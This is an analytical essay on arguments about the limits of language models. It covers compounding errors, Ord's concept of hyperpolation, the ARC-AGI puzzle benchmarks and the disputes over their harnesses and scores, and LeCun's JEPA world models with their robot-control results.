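Concentrating errors in a few key tokens does not by itself make long answers more reliable. If 9% of tokens are key and account for all the errors, a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of about 1.1% each, and the chance of getting all of them right is still 37%. Reliability improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, perhaps because even a long argument depends on a limited number of decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does.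 But the 9% they cite is a share of all tokens, and if that share holds at every length, key tokens increase in proportion to length. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their model together on a single benchmark.

The assumption that errors are permanent fails most clearly. Miranda suggests a model in which a system that goes off track has some chance of recovering at every step. If it goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and recovers with probability 0.02 per token, it will be on track at least 95% of the time, no matter how long the output is. If it instead caught nine errors in ten immediately but never fixed the tenth, its success rate would be down to 37% by 10,000 tokens. For very long tasks, being able to fix errors later matters most. Miranda proposes testing which model fits real systems better but reports no results.

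*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats early errors as a structural weakness, because a model can't take back a token and the mistake may spread through the rest of its reasoning. The tokens do stay, but the model can retract an earlier sentence in a later one, and a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and edit the file. Recovery is far from guaranteed. Sutskever gives the example of a model that alternates between two bugs. Even so, the paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning for language models rather than a replacement for them.

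Models can also recover from errors by trying more than once. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that samples several solutions and takes the most common answer, which raised scores on a set of grade-school math problems by 17.9 percentage points. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24, and searching through branching partial solutions raised its success rate from 4% to 74%. Repeated sampling works when the errors differ between attempts, but not when the model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

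LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that generating many candidates and picking the best was "incredibly wasteful." He may be right, but this is an objection about efficiency. He also said that language models reason primitively because they use the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question. He expected the design of systems that could plan their answers to be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. About six months later OpenAI released o1, which is autoregressive and uses more computation on hard problems by writing more before it answers.

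Even if all of LeCun's assumptions held, they would not imply a fixed limit on task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate that a system succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9%, and about 6,900 at 99.99%. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore multiply the feasible task length by ten. The paper also finds that the accuracy of real models is not constant over a long task.

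The long tasks that agents completed in 2026 are hard to explain unless agents can recover from their errors. The research group METR gives agents software tasks and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person would need. By early 2026 the strongest models could complete tasks of eight hours or more about half the time. If such a task took 100,000 tokens, for illustration, an agent that never recovered from an error could average no more than about one error per 144,000 tokens to succeed that often. It is much more plausible that agents make many mistakes and fix most of them. Success rates still fall as tasks get longer, so some mistakes do go unfixed, and LeCun's argument is partly right.

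The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 would be an even clearer case, if it stands. A model working in Lean can retry a faulty step until it passes. Miranda argues that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with a verifier and those without one. Most work has no equivalent of Lean. If nobody notices a bad assumption early in a consultant's report, everything that depends on it will be wrong. LeCun's argument is strongest in cases like this, although human consultants have the same problem.

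### Hyperpolation

A model could be reliable and still never have a truly new idea. The philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to make this worry precise in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). Suppose someone has measured the temperature at several points along a straight road. Estimating the temperature between two of those points is interpolation, and estimating it farther along the road is extrapolation. Ord uses "hyperpolation" for estimating it in the fields on either side, which lie in a direction that none of the data covers.

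Formally, he considers whether a new point x equals a weighted sum of the known points, Σαᵢxᵢ, with weights that add to 1. If the weights can all be between 0 and 1, estimating the value at x is interpolation. If some weight has to be negative or greater than 1, it is extrapolation. If no such weights exist, it is hyperpolation.

Infinitely many surfaces pass through any given curve, but Ord shows that hyperpolation can sometimes choose among them by simplicity. For example, the 400 in the curve cos(√(x² + 400)) looks arbitrary, but it equals 20², so the curve is a slice at y = 20 through the surface cos(√(x² + y²)). That surface is a circular ripple, and it is simpler than the slice. Similarly, someone who sees a lamp's curved patch of light on a wall can work out that the lamp casts a cone of light through the room.

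Ord puts quantum mechanics, Mendelian inheritance and non-Euclidean geometry in this category because they extended scientific thought in new directions. He suggests that generative models produce little truly original work because they are bad at hyperpolation. He found it "suggestive" that, as of 2024, no such model seemed to have produced a new result in mathematics or science.

The impossibility version of this argument holds that language models cannot have fundamentally new ideas, because such ideas lie outside the space of existing ones and language models can generalize only within that space. Ord makes a weaker claim. He describes a lack of ability, but leaves open whether any existing architecture could reconstruct the ripple or the cone.

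The second premise is hard to state both precisely and plausibly. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when data has many dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the known ones unless the amount of data grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Models that handle new photographs well are therefore already extrapolating. Hyperpolation in Ord's strict sense, by contrast, almost disappears when there is enough data. Every point on a plane is a weighted combination of any three points on it that aren't in a line. A language model trained on trillions of tokens would rarely encounter a point that isn't a weighted combination of points in its training data.

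Ord suggests extending the definition to curved surfaces within the larger space, which avoids this problem. But then the answer depends on how a system represents its data. He notes that the line through the ripple has only one value of y but passes through many distances from the center. For a learner that already represents points by their distance from the center, most of the ripple is ordinary interpolation. The hard part is coming up with that representation. This makes the argument similar to Byrnes's claim that models are good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new ones, and it needs an experiment just as much.

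Ord also gives two examples that weaken the impossibility version. The first is AI systems that turn a still photograph into a short video, which is hyperpolation into the dimension of time. They can do this because they were trained on videos, which contain many examples of how still images continue. The second is evolution. Mutation changes DNA mostly blindly, the environment tests the resulting organisms, and over three billion years this has led from single cells to eyes and brains. A language model that proposes ideas, combined with a checker that rejects the bad ones, has a somewhat similar structure. The model would not need to be good at judging unfamiliar ideas as long as the checker was good at it. For most scientific ideas, however, the only adequate checker is a slow and expensive experiment.

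The mathematical results of 2026 remove the evidence that Ord found suggestive in 2024, though they don't show that models can hyperpolate. The Decoder reports that in a debate with LeCun, the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown cited Math Olympiad problems that models solved without seeing them in training. This is fairly weak evidence of originality, because people write Olympiad problems to be solvable with known techniques.

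A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be much stronger evidence, but some doubts would remain even if the Lean verification held up. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that its ideas are new. Alpoge also worked on the proof, so we can't tell from the result alone who supplied the important ideas. And the hypothesis dates from 1859, so the proof doesn't meet Hassabis's harder test of coming up with the conjecture. Earlier in the year, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. A good test would be whether mathematicians start using concepts from the proof in unrelated work. Without such a test, a skeptic could call any result a recombination of old ideas after the fact, and could say the same of most human mathematics.

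### What an impossibility argument can establish

An impossibility argument applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions, and developers can often build systems that don't while keeping a language model as the main component. They can update the weights after deployment, let an agent revise its work, or have a checker test the model's proposals. Because a model with a scratchpad can in principle carry out any computation, the arguments also have to be about what is practical with limited resources, which changes as hardware and training methods improve.

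If Byrnes is right, longer context windows will never be enough for the deepest kind of learning, so they will not by themselves produce a self-sufficient community of AI scientists. That would be an important limit on one training method, but the remedy could still be a fairly simple outer loop around an existing model. Byrnes himself expects it to be a different kind of AI, which could arrive suddenly.

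## Puzzle benchmarks and program synthesis

Byrnes's and Ord's arguments both depend on whether a model can learn something its training did not prepare it for. The best-known test of this is François Chollet's series of puzzle benchmarks, ARC-AGI. Language models did badly on each version when it came out, and skeptics took the low scores as evidence that something was missing. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored above 95% on all three versions.

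### What the puzzles measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. He doesn't measure intelligence by skill alone, because developers can raise skill to almost any level with enough training data. If two beginners reach the same level at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 500, the first learned ten times as efficiently. The comparison is fair only if both started with similar knowledge, so Chollet designed his puzzles to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, simple geometry and counting, which children usually have by age four.

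*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical discussion written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical objection that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

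Each task in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019, shows the solver a few pairs of grids, typically three. A grid has up to 30 by 30 cells, each one of ten colors. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it correctly to a new grid in two attempts or fewer. Every task has a different rule. Two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%.

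ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, often several in one task. People need about 300 seconds for a task, compared with 30 for the first version. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run the benchmarks, tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people and kept those that at least two of them solved.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few keys and sometimes a mouse click, and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one,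 not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Official scores come from hidden tasks because developers can train on anything public. The foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which could leak because the tasks pass through the companies' servers. It reserves a fully private set for its competition. Each hidden set in ARC-AGI-3 has 55 games. The 25 public games are easier and share few mechanics with the hidden ones.

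### How program synthesis works

Chollet's proposed ingredient is program synthesis guided by a neural network. ARC puzzles suit it well because the rule behind each one is in effect a short program. Suppose each demonstration has several scattered shapes in the first grid and only the largest shape, flipped, in the second. A program-synthesis system would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Programmers supply a library of primitives, which are small operations such as "find the separate shapes," "keep the largest," "crop" and "flip."
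2. The system strings primitives together into candidate programs.
3. It runs each candidate on the demonstrations and discards any that gets a single cell wrong.
4. If several candidates survive, it usually keeps the shortest, which is the least likely to fit by coincidence.
5. It runs that program on the new grid.

Searching for the right program is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With 100 primitives, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, five-step programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second could try them all in just under three hours, but it would need about three million years to try all the ten-step programs.

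A neural network can shrink this search by looking at the grids and keeping only the five most promising primitives at each step. That leaves 5⁵, or 3,125, five-step programs, which take a few thousandths of a second to test. Even ten-step programs take only about ten seconds. But the network has to be accurate. If its five choices include the right primitive 90% of the time, the correct program survives five steps 59% of the time and ten steps only 35% of the time. Even an accurate network can't help if the library lacks an operation that the puzzle needs.

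The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, used brute-force search through hand-written primitives and solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. Similar methods dominated for another three years. Chollet and Knoop founded the company Ndea in early 2025 to develop the guided version, and they aimed to build AI that learns as efficiently as people do. None of the record scores below came from Ndea.

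### Hybrids of search and neural networks

One way to guide the search is to have a language model write whole programs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry by E. Pang in which a model writes Python programs, tests them on the demonstrations, revises them and saves useful pieces in a library for later puzzles, so people don't have to write all the primitives in advance. Jeremy Berman's entry does something similar with instructions in plain English. Another system, SOAR, also trains the model on its own search attempts, so the model gets better at guiding the search.

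Test-time training, which can also serve as a kind of memory, briefly trains an already trained network further on each new puzzle's demonstrations. The system then solves the puzzle with the adjusted weights instead of a program. This method reached 53.5% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the 2024 competition. A team from Nvidia used it to win the 2025 competition, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a task.

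Chollet and colleagues call all of these refinement loops, in which the system produces a candidate, gets feedback on it, improves it and repeats. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, sums up the 2025 competition's theme as "refinement is intelligence." Anyone can also build such a loop around a commercial model. The company Poetiq did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

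Chollet and colleagues also count a reasoning model's chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language. The length of these chains can vary greatly. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, Google's version for harder problems, used 138,000. If Chollet and colleagues are right that these chains are programs, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 because it was searching for programs, as Chollet had said a general AI would need to. A critic could answer that o3 was a language model with more training and no separate symbolic component, and that the ingredient Chollet thought was missing was therefore something language models could learn.

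This disagreement is mostly about what to call program synthesis. It matters more that pretraining alone probably would not have been enough. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models, which don't reason before answering, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. So the approach of 2023 was missing something, and developers added it by training language models in a new way, without replacing them.

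### The scores

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% | Brute-force program search |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | A leading competition entry | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | 75%, 88% | $200 and over $1,000 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3.0% | Model alone |
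| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Long reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
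| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Harness not listed |

The o3 result looks like a jump, but the method was much too expensive for ordinary use. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, notes that 11 months later Gemini 3 Pro reached the same 75% for about 49 cents a task, roughly 1/400 of o3's cost.

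OpenAI's lead on ARC-AGI-3 didn't last long either. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. These figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%, since the list doesn't separate results by harness. Still, three companies reached similar scores within about ten weeks, so the scores probably didn't depend on an insight that only one of them had.

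### The harness dispute

A harness is the software that passes a benchmark's tasks to a model and controls what carries over from one turn to the next. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness gave models a record of their past moves and brief notes but discarded their private reasoning after every move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped its oldest part.

OpenAI complained in July 2026 that this forced its GPT-5.6 Sol model to work out each game afresh at every turn. It reran the model with two settings from its own products, one that keeps earlier reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the higher score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score is from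 the harder hidden games.

According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that he would still rule out harnesses built for the benchmark, but he accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of harness.

People had good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. Its builders had targeted a few of the public games, and their strategies did not transfer. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no strategy for the games, and Astra's 99.9% covers the whole semi-private set. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimization, but that criticism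 would fit the Duke result better than Astra's.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes two better criticisms. First, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had taken different tests. Second, Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's harness with its reasoning turned off, while its best score on the standard harness was 62.7%. This is a little puzzling, since a model that isn't reasoning should have little reasoning to carry forward. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from the summaries of earlier play.

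OpenAI's version seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard version is also useful because it measures how well a model chooses what to write down. Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to depend on its own notes. This fits the suggestion in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that poor note-taking is the main limit on current models, though here a general setting removed the problem without any change to the model.

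### A jump or a series of steps

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change." In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls it a "meaningful step change." ARC Prize had studied the model's behavior closely, so its impression deserves some weight, but the scores look more like a fast series of steps than a single jump.

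In ARC-AGI-3, a model's score on a level is the human action count divided by the model's own, squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model must finish each level to reach the next.

Suppose a model plays as efficiently as the human baseline but has only a fixed chance of working out each level. Its average score would be about 4% with a 30% chance, 19% with a 60% chance, 69% with a 90% chance, and 96% with a 99% chance. A model could therefore get twice as good at working out unfamiliar rules and still score poorly, then seem to jump with the next improvement. For the strongest models, this compounding across levels probably matters more than the squaring, because ARC Prize found that a frontier model tends either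 to misunderstand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person.

Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives intermediate scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successive records on the standard harness were 0.50%, 1.5%, 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7%. To allow for the steep curve, we can compare the odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%. Each record multiplied the odds by between three and six, and Astra's step was not the largest. When the record was still 7.8%, Alberto wrote that extending the line on the chart would put saturation at the end of the year, and the line predicted the later scores well.

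The series isn't fully consistent. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation changed the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward and, because of the cost, did not retest the six earlier models. The prompt change may account for some of the early improvement. The scoring rules also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, half the figure in the paper's April revision.

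The steps may have been fairly even, but they all came within six months, so someone who checked the scores only twice a year would have seen a jump.

### What raised the scores

More search improves scores but costs more. Poetiq's loop added 23 points on ARC-AGI-2 at 38 times the cost. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at its highest, so more reasoning did not always raise the score. On the provider's harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score.

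Better scaffolding accounts for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, since the model was the same. Most of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% must have come from the models themselves, because they all used some version of the standard harness. It is hard to tell whether they became better at learning in general or had more practice at this kind of puzzle.

Models probably had some targeted practice for the first two versions of ARC. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids only as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colors. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the standard ARC color code. A developer could get a model to generate and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened, by accident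 or on purpose, but they can't say how much it raised the scores.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks after a little over four hours of training and testing on one processor, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant reported this result itself, and the tasks were public. If the result holds up, a system that can do nothing except ARC puzzles can match o3's first score, which supports the objection that the benchmark measures aptitude for a class of puzzle.

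The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits the model with strong logical reasoning and notes that it completed five public games no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. It also reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. That seems plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

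In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that what it had learned from or for the older format did not carry over to the newer one, though a small model might also simply be bad at long games.

Astra's behavior is some of the best evidence for real improvement. It wrote itself notes in a made-up algebraic shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened on screen. This is close to the program synthesis Chollet had called for, and a language model did it without a separate symbolic engine.

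In January 2026, by contrast, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning works only where a model has enough knowledge of the subject and gets exact feedback, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. They thought the remaining accuracy gap on the first two benchmarks was mostly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap would require new science, perhaps a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. ARC Prize later acknowledged that it had expected efficiency to keep separating AI from humans on ARC-AGI-3. Instead, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Either the theory was wrong or training had already given Astra the relevant knowledge.

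### What saturation can settle

OpenAI nearly tripled a low score by changing two settings, so such a score turned out to be poor evidence of a missing ingredient. A high score is more informative. Astra's high score shows that a language model can learn the rules and goals of unfamiliar games from a few moves, which is strong evidence against the claim that such models can only retrieve memorized patterns.

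This result is not evidence that nothing is missing. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is general AI, and it notes that its games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real work. The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes. Nothing in them resembles the video editor's six months on the job, or the years of accumulated learning that Byrnes thinks a frozen network can't imitate.

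Counting actions also covers only part of Chollet's definition, which adjusts for prior knowledge and experience. Astra had learned from vastly more text than any human tester, and possibly from a great many practice games. It could also do any amount of computing between moves without lowering its score. It still cost much more than the human testers, at about $340 a game on the provider's harness compared with roughly $13 per game attempted.

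In December 2024, Chollet proposed a broader test, asking whether people can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. The speed at which new tasks have to replace old ones is informative, though critics could call replacing them moving the goalposts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a system scored around 85%, ARC-AGI-2 lasted 11 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six. New puzzles of this general kind may soon stop being useful. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. A direct test of continual learning would need a different design, in which the same model returned to related games weeks later and was scored on how much it had retained.

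## World models as a successor to language models

ARC's games take place on small grids where the player can see every cell and each move has a definite result. Yann LeCun's case for a successor to language models starts from the physical world, which is only partly visible and less predictable. He has not softened his case since GPT-6 Astra's record. About two weeks after the record, he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. He offered his own architecture, JEPA, as a better path.

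### Why LeCun would not predict pixels

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. In a July 2026 talk covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun gave the example of a dropped bottle: people can predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will go. He said a model trained to predict video pixel by pixel produces a blurry average.

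The blur comes from averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose a white ball on a black table is equally likely to roll left or right, and the model is trained to minimize the squared error of each pixel. For a pixel that will be white (1) half the time and black (0) the other half, a guess of g has an expected squared error of ½(1−g)² + ½g², which is smallest at g = ½. The model therefore draws two gray balls, one on each side, although the real outcome is always one white ball on one side.

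This is a good objection to one way of training, but many video generators now avoid the problem by picking one possible future at random instead of averaging them all, which keeps their output sharp. LeCun's remaining objection is that predicting irrelevant detail is wasteful. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that a model that "predicts every detail of the future" will fail. A robot reaching for a cup doesn't need the exact position of every leaf outside the window, and a system that generates the leaves anyway has less capacity and time left for the cup.

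### The comparison with a four-year-old

LeCun also argues that text contains too little data. By his count, all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight alone.

The estimate for the child depends heavily on its assumptions. Four years include about 16,000 waking hours, or 58 million seconds, and the two optic nerves have about two million fibers. The total reaches 10¹⁴ bytes only if each fiber carries roughly one byte per second. An earlier version of the argument, reproduced in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), assumed ten bytes per second per fiber and only 10¹³ bytes of text, so it put the child 50 times ahead of the biggest language models. Some other estimates put the capacity of the optic nerves at 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would give the child 7 to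 72 trillion bytes, less than the text.

Even an exact byte count would not settle much, because it doesn't measure information. A camera pointed at a closed door all night records gigabytes of video, and "nobody came" summarizes nearly all of it. A sentence in a physics textbook may summarize thousands of observations. In Le's copy of his reply, LeCun says that this kind of learning needs redundancy, since a system can learn to predict one part of its data from another only if the parts are related. He is right about that, but it means the argument depends on the structure of video rather than on the number of bytes.

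A model from LeCun's former laboratory at Meta provides a better test of whether the quantity of data is the problem. V-JEPA 2, described below, was trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. At 256 by 256 pixels and four frames a second, a million hours comes to almost 3 × 10¹⁵ bytes before compression, nearly 30 times LeCun's estimate for the child. A robot using the model could grasp a box about one time in four. One large difference is that the child spent those waking hours acting on things, while the robot's developers had 62 hours of robot data.

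A reader replying to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also argues that blind and deafblind people are evidence against explaining human intelligence by the abundance of sensory data, and proposes including them in comparisons between humans and models. The reader points out that leading models train on images too, which a fair count would include.

The developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) notes that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times more language than children do. The possible explanations he lists for this gap include children's grounding in several senses, the conceptual knowledge they already have, and the interactive, social nature of what they hear. LeCun argues for the first, but his argument doesn't rule out the others.

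### How JEPA learns and plans

JEPA stands for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. It predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the pixels. In the version used to control robots, it works as follows:

1. An encoder, E, turns the current camera image oₜ into a list of numbers, E(oₜ), called its representation.
2. The encoder, or a slowly changing copy of it, does the same for the image that actually came next, giving the target E(oₜ₊₁).
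3. A second network, the predictor P, takes E(oₜ) and the robot's action aₜ and estimates the target. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the difference.
4. A safeguard stops the encoder from making the task trivially easy.
5. To plan, the system tries out many possible actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of a goal image.

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a compact form of the penalty that training reduces. Leaving out the step that encodes the action, it is

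L = ‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(E).

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations. The second, R, penalizes an encoder that discards too much information, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Without a safeguard of this kind, the encoder could return the same numbers for every image, a failure researchers call collapse. The predictor would always be right, so the first term would be zero, but the representation would contain no information about the images. V-JEPA 2 prevents this by computing the targets with a separate copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the main encoder's past weights. Training never adjusts that copy directly to make the targets easier to predict. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses the R term instead. This term pushes the representations of different images to spread out in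 a bell-shaped cloud, so an encoder that mapped everything to one point would incur a large penalty. The model has only 15 million parameters, and a single graphics processor can train it in a few hours.

V-JEPA 2 plans by guided search. It draws 800 candidate actions at random, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, draws new candidates around them and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out one action, takes a new picture and plans again, so one wrong prediction doesn't necessarily ruin the attempt.

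### What V-JEPA 2 achieved

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a world model in two stages. Internet video doesn't come with a record of anyone's actions, so in the first stage they hid patches of each clip and trained a billion-parameter encoder and a predictor to fill in the representations of the hidden patches. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. They tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, without further training, on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

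They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy demonstrated actions, and with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they adapted to predict the results of a robot's actions. They tested Cosmos in only one of the laboratories.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
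| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | 60% | Not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | 70% | Not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

These are impressive results for so little robot data, but each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, and eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers also broke the pick-and-place tasks into steps for the system, which chose the individual movements. They gave it a picture of the object in the gripper and another of it near its destination, as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

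The comparison with Cosmos is the most direct test of LeCun's claim about waste. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose an action from 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds with 800. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes this as a roughly fifteenfold speed advantage, but it is about 150-fold per candidate. At four minutes per action, picking up and placing one object would take over an hour. Cosmos's low success rates are weaker evidence, because it searched fewer candidates and its developers might have got better results from it. As far as Assran and colleagues knew, nobody had previously reported using Cosmos to control a robot.

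### The newest results

Assran and colleagues identified long tasks as a weakness. Prediction errors compound, as LeCun says they do in language models, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. People plan at several levels, deciding to go to the shop for milk before deciding where to put each foot. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper from LeCun's company AMI Labs and several universities, does something similar by stacking several JEPAs. Each level predicts over steps twice as long as the level below and passes its predictions down as subgoals.

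In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with a one-level model and 73% with a three-level model, which also used less computation to plan. The added levels introduced both subgoals and more abstract representations, so Zhang and colleagues tested the two separately. Using subgoals without the more abstract representations achieved a little over half of the full system's success rate. Using the three-level model's higher levels only to judge distance from the goal, without subgoals, achieved at most 22%. But adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%, and on a block-pushing task even the three-level model did poorly, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well.

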